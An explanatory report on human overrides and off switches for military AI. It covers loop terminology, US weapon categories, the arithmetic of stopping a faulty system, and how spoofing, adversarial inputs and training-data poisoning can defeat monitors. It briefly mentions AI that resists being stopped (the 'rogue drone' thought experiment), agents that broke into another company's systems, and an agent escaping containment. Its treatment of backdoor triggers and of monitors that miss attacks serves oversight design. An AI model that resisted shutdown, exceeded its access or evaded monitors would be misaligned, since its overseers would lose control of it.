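# Human Override and Off Switches for Military AI

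## What it means for a person to control a military AI system

Military AI systems are weapons and software that use artificial intelligence to help find, choose and attack targets. Some shoot, while others give officers in a headquarters tracks, assessments or lists of possible targets. Armed forces want them because they are fast and because a weapon that doesn't need a constant radio link can keep working after an enemy cuts communications.

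The usual reassurance about military AI systems is that a person can stop them. The US military has made this one of its five ethical principles for AI. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Disengaging and deactivating are different acts. A *human override* is a person's ability to change, pause, refuse or take over what a system is doing. An *off switch*, or kill switch, is one form of override that stops the whole system, or cuts its power or access, in one action.

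The term "kill switch" also applies to civilian AI. In July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI models to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). British members of parliament backed a power to close datacentres that host a dangerous system (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). Stopping a weapon in the middle of a fight is a different problem because doing so can also get people killed.

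### One engagement in six steps

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun that US Navy ships carry against missiles and aircraft that have got past their other defenses. It first went to sea in 1980, decades before today's AI, but it already does by itself most of what now worries people about military AI. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, an undated naval training text, describes a manual mode, in which the computer recommends and an operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the computer handles the whole engagement.

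1. *Sensing.* The search radar picks up a fast object low over the water, and the tracking radar follows it. A person can intervene by checking the track against another source, such as a lookout or another ship's radar, or by taking a faulty sensor out of use.
2. *Classifying.* The computer evaluates the track and labels it a threat. In newer systems a trained model may do this, meaning a program that has derived its rules from examples. People influence this step mostly beforehand, when they write the program, choose the examples or set limits on what the system may treat as a target.
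3. *Displaying.* A control panel shows the operator a "recommend fire" indication. The operator can look for more information elsewhere, but anything the panel omits has to reach the operator by some other route.
4. *Deciding.* The operator accepts the recommendation or refuses it. Most talk of human control is about this moment.
5. *Commanding.* The operator's order travels from the panel to the gun. Someone can still countermand it, provided that the second message arrives in time. Aboard ship the distance is short; an order to a drone may have to cross a continent by satellite.
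6. *Acting.* The gun fires. A person can cut the burst short but cannot call back rounds already in the air.

The last step, firing at the missile or aircraft, is quick. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists the gun's firing rate as 4,500 rounds a minute and its capacity as 1,550 rounds, so a continuous burst would empty it in about 21 seconds. The system then assesses whether it has destroyed the target, which starts the chain again.

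In automatic mode, the system goes straight from classifying a target to commanding the gun, without needing anyone's consent. The operator can still follow events and use a manual override to disengage a target. A navy accepts this because there is so little time to respond. According to the same training text, a ship engages an anti-ship cruise missile less than a minute after first detecting it, and an operator in manual mode has only part of that minute.

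### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and engineers usually describe the person's place in this chain using the term "loop", the process that leads to a decision. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene. The Phalanx has a human in the loop in manual mode and a human on the loop in automatic mode.

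Systems with a human in the loop and systems with a human on the loop behave differently when the operator does nothing. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) explains that a system with a human in the loop stops and waits for a positive action. It therefore won't fire if the operator is distracted, confused or dead, whereas a system with a human on the loop will fire unless the operator intervenes.

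In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, argues that the US military should stop using the terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" to evaluate AI. DiNapoli points out that a person's position depends on where one draws the loop, and uses adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, as an example. A driver who steers and sets the cruise control is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is only managing speed and distance. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside a crewed fighter whose pilot "calls plays" for them, and that description alone doesn't establish whether the pilot is in, on or out of the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

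DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement. American diplomats have made much the same point. An operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes is in the loop by any definition, but the US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons said that such an operator "would be exercising little, if any, judgment" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

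DiNapoli would replace it with *meaningful human control*. A glossary that Brookings (2024) published for a dialogue between American and Chinese experts breaks this into components: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the action is lawful, and designers, testers and trainers have made the operators' control effective. This is a better standard, though it is harder to verify at a glance. The loop terms are still useful if whoever uses them also names the step. For example, an inspector can check the claim that a person approves every firing command, but would have to ask which loop is meant by "there is a human in the loop".

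### The US weapon categories

The American definitions depend on who selects the target. The machine's sophistication does not matter, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. The definitions date from January 2023 and may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 requires the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego says the deadline is 90 days.

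An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Tan (2026) cites the Russian V2U drone as a real example in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* can also select and engage targets by itself, but it is designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The Phalanx in automatic mode fits this description.

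A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The machine may search for, track and identify targets, set priorities among the chosen ones and time the shot. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun is semi-autonomous by Firlej and Taeihagh's account, because motion detectors find the target automatically but the trigger is not autonomous. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone with orders to attack any tank of a certain model in a certain valley would count as autonomous, even though a person chose both the model and the valley.

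Under the 2023 US policy, an "operator" is always a person. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the policy dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as "a person who operates ...". Having a second AI program monitor the first would therefore not make a weapon operator-supervised.

The Congressional Research Service matches semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop, and autonomous ones with a human out of the loop. These pairings can mislead anyone who wants to know whether a weapon can be stopped. Semi-autonomous weapons include "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves on a target that a person has picked. That person may be unable to change the missile's course after launch. The directive treats operator-supervised weapons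 as a subclass of autonomous weapons, so the label "autonomous" doesn't show whether a weapon has an override. The Phalanx, for example, is classed as autonomous, but its operator can break off an engagement while the gun is firing.

News reports add to the confusion about which weapons are autonomous. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, as an example of fielded autonomous weapons, and describes it as a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. But even with automatic aiming, the Bullfrog is semi-autonomous if a person picks each drone.

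US policy does not require a human in the loop, although Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often speak as if it did. The policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then operates on its own.

### Software that recommends but does not fire

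A *decision-support system* is software that recommends targets or assessments to people but fires nothing itself. The US directive does not cover it because it is not a weapon. DiNapoli sees a regulatory gap where the military uses AI to develop targets, which means studying what an enemy has and working out what to strike. This report treats such software together with weapons because the person's decision depends on what the software senses, classifies and displays.

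The difference between a system that advises its crew and one that fires on its own can be small. The Ship Self-Defense System, a naval program described in *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, combines detections from a ship's radars, its electronic sensors and the equipment that distinguishes friend from foe. It builds a single track for each object and ranks the threats. When the crew uses it as a decision aid, it displays "recommend engage." In automatic mode, it fires the weapons or launches decoys itself. Both modes use the same detections and ranking, so if the software mistakes an airliner for an attacker, it does so in either mode. The only added protection in the decision-aid mode is that one person has a few seconds to question the display.

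Analysts at a headquarters may have hours instead of seconds to judge a recommendation from decision-support software, which helps if they can consult something other than the software's output. Unlike a gun crew, they also face the problem that switching off the software stops new recommendations but does not cancel a strike already ordered on the basis of an earlier one. An override for such software must therefore also be able to stop the people and weapons acting on its recommendations.

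### Stopping the system or refusing one target

If the operator of a Phalanx in automatic mode learns that one of the approaching tracks is a friendly aircraft returning low and fast, the operator can use the manual override to disengage that target while the gun keeps guarding the ship against everything else. Shutting down the gun with an off switch would keep the aircraft just as safe, but the ship would lose its innermost defense, and the gun would not fire at a missile a few miles behind the aircraft.

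The off switch is the better tool if the gun has a fault and keeps picking out friendly aircraft, because an operator refusing them one at a time will eventually fail to refuse one in time. Other forms of override, such as a temporary hold on firing, lie between refusing a single target and switching the system off. Before the operator can use any of them to correct an error, somebody has to find out that the system is wrong.

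### Four kinds of bad data

That discovery depends on data that may be false, outdated or manipulated, whether by accident or by an enemy. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, alongside software errors and human mistakes. Four kinds of bad data matter most for an override, and they enter the chain at different points.

*Spoofing* means sending a false signal that a sensor or receiver accepts as real. For example, a drone that picks up a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal may calculate a position many miles from its real one.

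An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has altered to make a trained model misread it. A pattern painted on a truck might make an image classifier label it a bus, though a person looking at the same picture would see a truck with odd paint.

In *data poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model. The model may then perform well in ordinary tests and fail only on the objects or markings the attacker chose.

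Outdated records can lead to a mistaken strike without any attack on the system. A database may still list a building as a barracks years after the soldiers left and a clinic moved in. An operator relying on that record can approve a strike on the clinic, and the weapon can hit it with every sensor working properly.

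## How bad data can defeat an off switch

An off switch stops a faulty system only if someone or something notices the fault, a person or an automatic rule decides in time to stop the system, the command reaches the system, and the system carries it out. Engineers can test the last step by pressing the button repeatedly and counting how often the machine stops. Bad data can prevent the first step, because an operator whose display falsely shows a hostile missile has no reason to use the switch, however well it works.

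In October 2018, the same Boeing 737 MAX had the same fault on two flights, but only the second crashed. An automatic system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The sensor was giving false readings, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down in ordinary flight. Two cutout switches in the cockpit could disable the mechanism MCAS used to do this. On the first flight, the crew "eventually observed and recognized" the uncommanded movement, flipped the switches and trimmed the aircraft by hand from then on, according to findings from the official Indonesian inquiry, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), reproduced by AirInsight. The next crew faced identical failures and kept the plane under control for about ten minutes, Fortune (2018) reported. They did not use the switches, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report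 finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, and all 189 people aboard died.

The second crew knew that something was wrong, because they were fighting the nose-down movement. But to use an off switch, operators must recognize a fault well enough to see that it calls for the switch. The Indonesian investigators found that no immediate indication in the cockpit connected the movement with the procedure that would have ended it.

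Captains and missile crews see most of a battle on screens, after computers have combined the readings of many sensors. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), which draws on an interview with former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, concludes that operators who get all their data from the machine are not really "an independent check on its operations".

### The arithmetic of a stop

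Suppose, purely for illustration, that a crew notices 95% of faults. It decides in time in 90% of the cases it has noticed, its command gets through 99% of the time, and the switch works 99.9% of the time. Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have succeeded, so the share of faults that the crew stops is their product:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.85

The crew stops about 85% of faults. Now suppose that bad data hides most faults and the crew notices only 20% of them:

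0.2 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.18

The crew now stops about 18% of faults, though the switch still works 99.9% of the time. A test report that gave only the switch's reliability would be the same in both cases.

The product can never be higher than its smallest factor. If the crew notices only 20% of faults, at most 20% will be stopped, even if every other step works perfectly. Spending money on the switch barely helps, because in the first calculation a perfect switch would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the product.

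Bad data may also lower the second factor, because an operator who half suspects a fault but sees a reassuring display may hesitate. If that cuts the chance of a timely decision from 90% to 50%, the crew stops about 10% of faults. The second step can also fail when the data is perfect. In The Gilmer Mirror's *The human override that military AI needs before it fails* (2026), the behavioral scientist Gleb Tsipursky calls an emergency stop button a poor safeguard when nobody knows who may press it. A system might also resist being stopped. The best-known military story of this kind is about a US Air Force "rogue drone" that supposedly killed its operator in a simulation in 2023. The colonel who told the story said it was a "thought experiment", according to The Western Journal's *Air Force Colonel Denies AI Drone Killed Pilot*.

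A noticing rate far below 95% is plausible. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the AI company Anthropic, which uses AI to monitor its own AI systems, tested the monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped detection in every trial, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. The systems were not weapons. Anthropic also designed the attacks for the test, so the result is not a rate for ordinary faults, though an enemy's deceptions would not be ordinary faults either.

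### Faults that look normal

Bad data defeats the switch most simply by making a fault look like normal operation. This leads to a *missed stop*, in which someone should have stopped the system but nobody did. If a model labels a farm truck as a missile launcher, the operator sees a launcher on the screen with the same color and confidence score as a real one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defense system misidentified a British jet as hostile, and its operator did not override the firing decision in time. Both of the jet's crew members died, according to Breaking Defense.

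Data poisoning can plant such a fault before anyone fields the system. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, measured how much corrupted text an attacker would need. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

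Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest; 100 documents were not enough. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team judged success by how much the trigger raised a standard measure of how unpredictable a model's text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised the measure by more than 200 in the poisoned models.

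The backdoored model's normal behavior without the trigger matters most for an off switch, because typical evaluations can miss such a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues warn. The team also poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The finished model refused them except when the trigger words were present. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

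None of this shows that anyone could poison a particular targeting system. Gibberish is one of the easiest failures for an operator to notice, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it during training. They tested language models, which learn from public web pages that strangers can edit. An armed force that trains an image classifier on its own guarded footage gives an attacker fewer chances to tamper with the data. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened a related backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The experiments do undermine the common reassurance that a large enough training set will dilute a small amount of poison.

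Adversarial inputs fool a model after it has been trained. In published demonstrations, researchers have made an image classifier label a turtle as a rifle and used strips of tape to make a stop sign register as a speed limit. These examples are several years old and come from civilian systems. ARI, a US advocacy group that works on AI policy, cites the tape demonstration in an April 2026 paper on military AI but gives no success rate against a fielded weapon. In IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argues that such attacks are more likely in war than on the road because they take careful preparation, and armed forces want to send AI into areas where an enemy has the time and the control over the surroundings to prepare them.

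Danks also points out that these tricks rarely work on people. That is a good reason to keep a person involved, but only if the person sees the picture. In surveillance, software often sifts the images first because there are too many for people to view. Some of that software runs on the sensor itself and may pass on only what it flags as unusual, without keeping the original picture. The analyst then receives the word "rifle" with no image to check it against.

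A fault can look normal even when no enemy caused it. Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in surveillance imagery, was trained largely on footage of Afghanistan. According to ARI, when the US military used it to follow refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use until the model had been trained on satellite images of Ukraine. People noticed this failure, probably because the model was failing so broadly. An error confined to one type of vehicle in one region would be harder to spot. An operator with a separate camera on the target might well detect an error caused by poisoned data, so ARI overstates the problem when it says that operators of a poisoned model would have no means of detecting the corruption in real time.

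Outdated records can also go unnoticed. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, one of about 1,000 targets that day, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that the likely cause was outdated data fed into the system, and that questions remain about Maven's role.

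### Automatic cut-offs that share the fault

One remedy for missed faults is an automatic cut-off that doesn't depend on people's attention. If the crew that notices 20% of faults is given a monitor that independently detects 80% of them, both will miss a fault 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time, so the share noticed rises to 84%. With the other three factors unchanged, the share of faults stopped rises from 18% to about 75%.

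The calculation assumes that the monitor and the crew miss faults independently. If the monitor reads the same corrupted input as the system it guards, it can miss the same faults as the crew. In the worst case, the figure stays at 18% and the monitor adds no protection. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables two safeguards because both depend on the same thing. For example, a drone may carry a cut-off that ends its flight if it leaves a permitted area. If the cut-off gets its position from the same satellite-navigation receiver as the autopilot, a spoofed signal that leads the drone astray can also make the cut-off calculate a position inside the boundary.

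Adding sensors helps against some faults. MCAS relied on a single sensor. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing changed it to act only if two sensors agree, so one broken sensor can no longer set it off. The change protects less against anything that misleads both sensors in the same way. More sensors can also give an attacker more openings. Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University told a 2019 military conference that a modern fighter engine has some 5,000 sensors, each a possible entry point for false data or malicious code, according to Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*.

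Under Boeing's rule, MCAS does nothing when its sensors disagree, which works because an airliner can fly without it. If the Phalanx followed the same rule, an enemy could stop the gun from firing by corrupting one of two sensors.

### Stops that an enemy provokes

Silencing a working gun in this way is a *false stop*. The enemy only has to supply data that looks like a malfunction, and the crew or the automatic cut-off will stop the gun, so the enemy doesn't need to break any encryption or get hold of the switch. American officials have considered using the same approach against enemies. At the 2019 conference Mike Kramer, who worked on technology and strategy at a Pentagon office for countering improvised weapons, called an enemy's autonomous systems "an attack surface" and said, "We are attacking the autonomy, not just the platform." Kramer was describing an approach and reported no results.

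A crew can set its monitor to trigger more easily so that it misses fewer faulty engagements, but it will then stop more sound ones. For example, a monitor might give each engagement a suspicion score and stop any that scores above a threshold. If 10 of 1,000 engagements are faulty, a monitor with a low threshold might stop 9 of them, along with 99 of the 990 sound ones. With a higher threshold, it might stop only 10 sound engagements but miss 4 faulty ones instead of 1. To reduce both kinds of error, the monitor needs information that separates faulty engagements from sound ones more clearly.

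Bad data can make the scores of faulty engagements resemble those of sound ones. As the scores become more alike, the crew must accept more false stops for each additional fault it catches. If they become indistinguishable, a crew that wants to catch nine in ten faulty engagements must also stop nine in ten sound ones. Lowering the threshold for a stop also makes it easier for an enemy to shut the system down deliberately, because the data it feeds in doesn't have to look as suspicious.

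Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. After some of its AI agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule that favors stopping. When its monitoring flags dangerous behavior, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. A false stop there mostly wastes computing time and delays work. A ship under missile attack doesn't have 30 minutes, and a false stop may lead to the loss of the ship.

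### Air France 447

A stop triggered by bad data can make matters worse, as a civilian accident illustrates. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying on autopilot across the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The aircraft's computers detected inconsistent readings, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

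According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigator, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right-hand display for 61 at most. Correct readings returned, but the crew never worked out that the aircraft was stalling. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

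Within 11 seconds, one of the pilots had noticed the bad data and said "we've lost the speeds." But the messages on their displays listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and no message made clear that the computers had found the speeds inconsistent. Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither had in-flight training at high altitude in that procedure or in flying by hand.

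The stall warning also depended on the speed readings. By design, the computers treated the aircraft's angle to the airflow as invalid whenever measured speed fell below 60 knots, and without a valid angle the warning stopped. Deep in the stall, the readings fell below that limit, so the alarm went silent when the danger was greatest. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the alarm started again. At least twice, the pilot then pulled the nose back up and the alarm stopped. Crews on earlier flights with faulty speed readings had tended to dismiss the stall warning as spurious.

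It is debatable whether the autopilot should have disconnected. According to Breaking Defense, it should not have. But Airbus's and Air France's procedures for unreliable airspeed called for disconnecting it, and the BEA suggests this was to avoid erroneous commands. An autopilot flying on a false reading of 60 knots could itself have endangered the aircraft. The disconnection looks defensible, and the weak point was the handover to two surprised pilots, who were given no clear explanation and had to fly in a mode they had hardly practiced. Designers of a weapon that hands control to its crew whenever its data looks wrong would have to solve the same problem, knowing that an enemy could trigger the handover at a time of its choosing.

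In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash of Flight AF447 (Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*). The judgment reversed a 2023 acquittal, and Airbus said in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. If the conviction stands, the companies will bear the responsibility even though the pilots had the controls.

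### Where the argument runs out

Bad data can defeat an off switch only to the extent that the trigger depends on that data. A timer that shuts a weapon down after an hour will work regardless of the weapon's sensor data, as long as nobody can tamper with its clock. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, had this kind of shutoff, according to Breaking Defense. Timers are crude, since this one would let a faulty weapon do damage for up to an hour and would also stop a weapon that was working perfectly. But an enemy who wanted to keep a faulty weapon running would have to defeat the clock as well as the sensors.

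People can also serve as independent triggers. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to alert superiors when a computerized warning system reported an American missile launch, because he believed, correctly, that the report was false. Keating compares that case with one from 2026. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons program. Aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the error. The episode shows that a late stop is possible, but public accounts don't explain how the error was discovered.

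The Chinese ship case also shows that the argument applies to other forms of human control, which weakens it as an objection to off switches in particular. The false report misled the people who would have given the order, so nobody needed to deceive a weapon. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that in a fast-moving fight, human operators face the same informational constraints as the system and have far less capacity to process data. A person who could have refused the target, paused the mission or taken over the controls would have had no more reason to do so than to press an off switch.

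The off switch is in one respect harder for bad data to defeat than the finer forms of override, because the operator needs less information to use it. To refuse a single target on the Phalanx, the operator has to know which of several tracks is the friendly aircraft, but can shut the gun down knowing only that one of them is. A radio call reporting a friendly aircraft nearby, without its position, would justify switching off if the captain could accept the risk to the ship.

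## Choosing what the override should do

More selective overrides, such as refusing a single track on the Phalanx, stop less of the system than an off switch does, but most require the operator to know more.

Public debate often treats different forms of override as the same thing. Open to Debate's *Wartime Kill Switch* (2025), the notice for a public debate, defines a kill switch as a mechanism "designed to shut down or override autonomous weapon systems". The AI Kill Switch Act covers more than its name suggests. It includes throttling, suspension and shutdown, which TechTarget describes as "graduated intervention". Weapon designers have more options than those three.

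### From a question to a shutdown

Nine override modes follow, roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

The mildest override is to *ask for more evidence*. If a drone's software labels a truck as a missile launcher, the operator might order another pass from a different angle. That delays one attack while the drone keeps flying and tracking the truck, and the operator needs only a doubt to order it. A weapon can also start the exchange. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the 2012 version of the US directive called for a weapon to seek further input or break off if it could not complete an engagement as its operator intended. Asking achieves nothing if the new evidence comes from the same corrupted sensor. It is also useless if the weapon fires while the operator waits for an answer, so the request has to suspend the attack.

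A *veto* cancels one action and leaves everything else running. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher's proposal for a safety switch on lethal weapons, includes a rule of this kind, under which the weapon keeps tracking a target that surrenders but does not attack it. To use a veto, the operator has to know which action is wrong. A veto also leaves the cause of the error in place, so the system may repeat it seconds later. The crew of the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018 had something close to a veto, because the trim switches on their control wheels could reverse each nose-down movement by MCAS. But MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go of the switches. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, reports more than 20 of these movements in about the last six minutes of the flight, and the crew did not fully counter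 the last few.

A *hold* stops all firing but keeps the sensors tracking, so the crew can resume quickly. To use it, the operator needs to know only that at least one target is wrong. The ship or unit is exposed during the hold, and a busy crew may forget that it is on. Automatic expiry keeps a forgotten hold from continuing indefinitely, but it also lets the system start firing again without a new decision.

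An operator can also *restrict the area or the target type*. A commander who learns that refugees are using a road can exclude the road and let attacks continue elsewhere, or exclude trucks and still allow tanks. To set either limit, the commander has to know where the error is or what kind of object it affects. Bad data can defeat both limits. A drone whose position data has been spoofed may attack inside the excluded area, and a rule against attacking trucks does not protect a truck that the software has labeled a tank.

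*Taking manual control* stops the software from deciding but keeps the vehicle, its sensors and its weapons in use. It is the hardest option for the operator, who must know what the system is doing at the moment of the handover and have the skill to carry on. The pilots of Air France 447 had to take over in this way and failed. Manual control may also still depend on the computer. In the Phalanx's manual mode, for example, the operator acts on the computer's recommendation.

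*Aborting after launch* ends one attack while the launcher and any other munitions carry on. The operator must know which munition is heading for which target, how many seconds are left and where the munition will go instead. An abort fails if the command arrives too late. It can also do harm if nobody has planned where the munition will go, since one diverted from a clinic may hit a house.

To *disable one function*, such as automatic target recognition, the operator has to know which function is at fault. The cameras, navigation and communications keep working if they don't depend on the disabled function. A shared switch can also turn off something the operator still needs. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the switches that stopped MCAS, the software that automatically pushed the nose down, also disabled the pilots' own electric control of the stabilizer.

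*Returning to an earlier software version* removes a fault that came with an update. The system keeps its functions but loses the update's other improvements, which may include the ability to recognize a new enemy decoy. Technicians have to know when the fault was introduced. If someone planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data two years ago, last month's version has it too. This mode is for use between missions, and it doesn't withdraw targets that the faulty version has already recommended.

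Finally, a *shutdown* stops everything the switch reaches. The operator needs to know very little about the fault but needs to know what will happen once the system is off.

The table matches these modes to four kinds of system. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles until it finds a target, and then dives into it. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another.

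| Mode | Loitering munition | Ship's missile defense | Drone swarm | Target-recommendation system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more evidence | Another pass before the dive | Another ship's radar, if seconds allow | A closer look by one drone | The original image and its date |
| Veto one action | Refuse this target | Refuse this track | Refuse the target for every drone, not only the nearest | Reject the recommendation |
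| Hold all actions | Keep circling while fuel lasts | Very brief, because the ship is exposed | Keep flying with weapons locked | Stop passing on recommendations |
| Restrict area or type | Shrink the search area | Exclude a friendly flight path | Shrink the area or drop a target type | Drop a category, such as buildings |
| Take manual control | Practical with live video | Operator fires; little time to judge | Practical for a few drones at most | Analysts develop the targets themselves |
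| Abort after launch | Essential: break off the dive | Impossible for shells; some missiles may allow it | Call off drones already attacking | Cancel the strike order as well as the database entry |
| Disable one function | Target recognition | A faulty sensor or automatic firing | Sharing of targets between drones | One data feed or the ranking |
| Return to earlier software | Before launch only | In port, or while another ship gives cover | Between missions, on all drones at once | Any time, followed by a check of past recommendations |
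| Shut down | On the ground | No threat nearby, or the gun is the greater danger | After landing | Usually safe once people stop acting on its lists |

A designer who can include only a few modes should choose them to suit each system. The loitering munition most needs an abort, and the ship's defense most needs a veto, because the crew can rarely do without the gun entirely. A swarm most needs a hold that reaches every drone. Otherwise, one drone may take over a target that the operator has refused to let another drone attack. A target-recommendation system most needs a way to trace each recommendation to the orders based on it and cancel those orders.

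### When "off" is not the safe state

A system's safe state is the condition it enters when it is stopped or loses contact. In industrial plants, engineers can often treat "off" as the safe state. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt the process when they detect hazardous conditions.

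Many weapons have no single safe state. A loitering munition on its launcher is safest with the power off. If it loses power in the air, it falls wherever it is, perhaps with a live warhead. While it is circling, a better response is to disarm the warhead and fly to an empty area that the planners chose beforehand. Once it is diving, there may only be time to steer it away from people. So a single "stop" command has to produce different behavior in different phases of the flight, and the designers have to decide on each in advance. They have to make much the same choice about what the munition does when it loses contact.

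Shutting down a ship's missile defense leaves the ship exposed to incoming missiles, whereas the danger after shutting down a target-recommendation system comes from strikes already ordered.

### Where to stop a system, and who holds the control

An operator can't always reach the best place to stop a system. The CSET guide distinguishes several *intervention levels*, from the hardware and buildings an AI system runs on to the software and communications it acts through. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, the people or organizations technically able to carry out a shutdown. An intervention owner may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner.

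Controls at the same level can be narrow or broad. Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of a network operator, who can block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. At the infrastructure level, someone can disconnect one chip or a whole data center. Broad actions tend to cause more collateral disruption.

The right action depends on what has gone wrong. If a malicious customer is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block the customer's address or restrict access to the model without interrupting other customers. If an AI agent has escaped from a contained environment without its operator's knowledge, blocking one address may achieve little, and several owners may have to coordinate broader shutdowns. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever issues a shutdown order should identify the source of the incident, the least disruptive action that would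 stop it, who owns that control and how to reach them, and how to verify that the action worked.

The guide is about civilian AI, but a target-recommendation system running in a commercial data center would raise the same questions. The unit could close one analyst's account, the contractor could withdraw a faulty model, and the data center's owner could cut the power. If one image feed is out of date, blocking that feed is enough. Cutting the power might also take down software that hospitals or supply units rely on. If an enemy has taken over the channel that distributes software updates, every copy of the system is suspect, so a broad shutdown makes more sense.

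The advice to choose the least disruptive action works best when the crew has time to diagnose the fault. A crew that tries three narrow controls in turn may not find the right one until after the weapon has fired. When harm is imminent and the cause is unclear, it is better to stop more of the system than necessary and then restore the parts that are found to work properly, provided the crew can do without them until then.

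### The 737 MAX cut-out

One Boeing 737 MAX crew used the plane's off switches, which worked, and still crashed. The switches cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the stabilizer so they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column to hold the nose at the right angle. MCAS moved the same stabilizer automatically.

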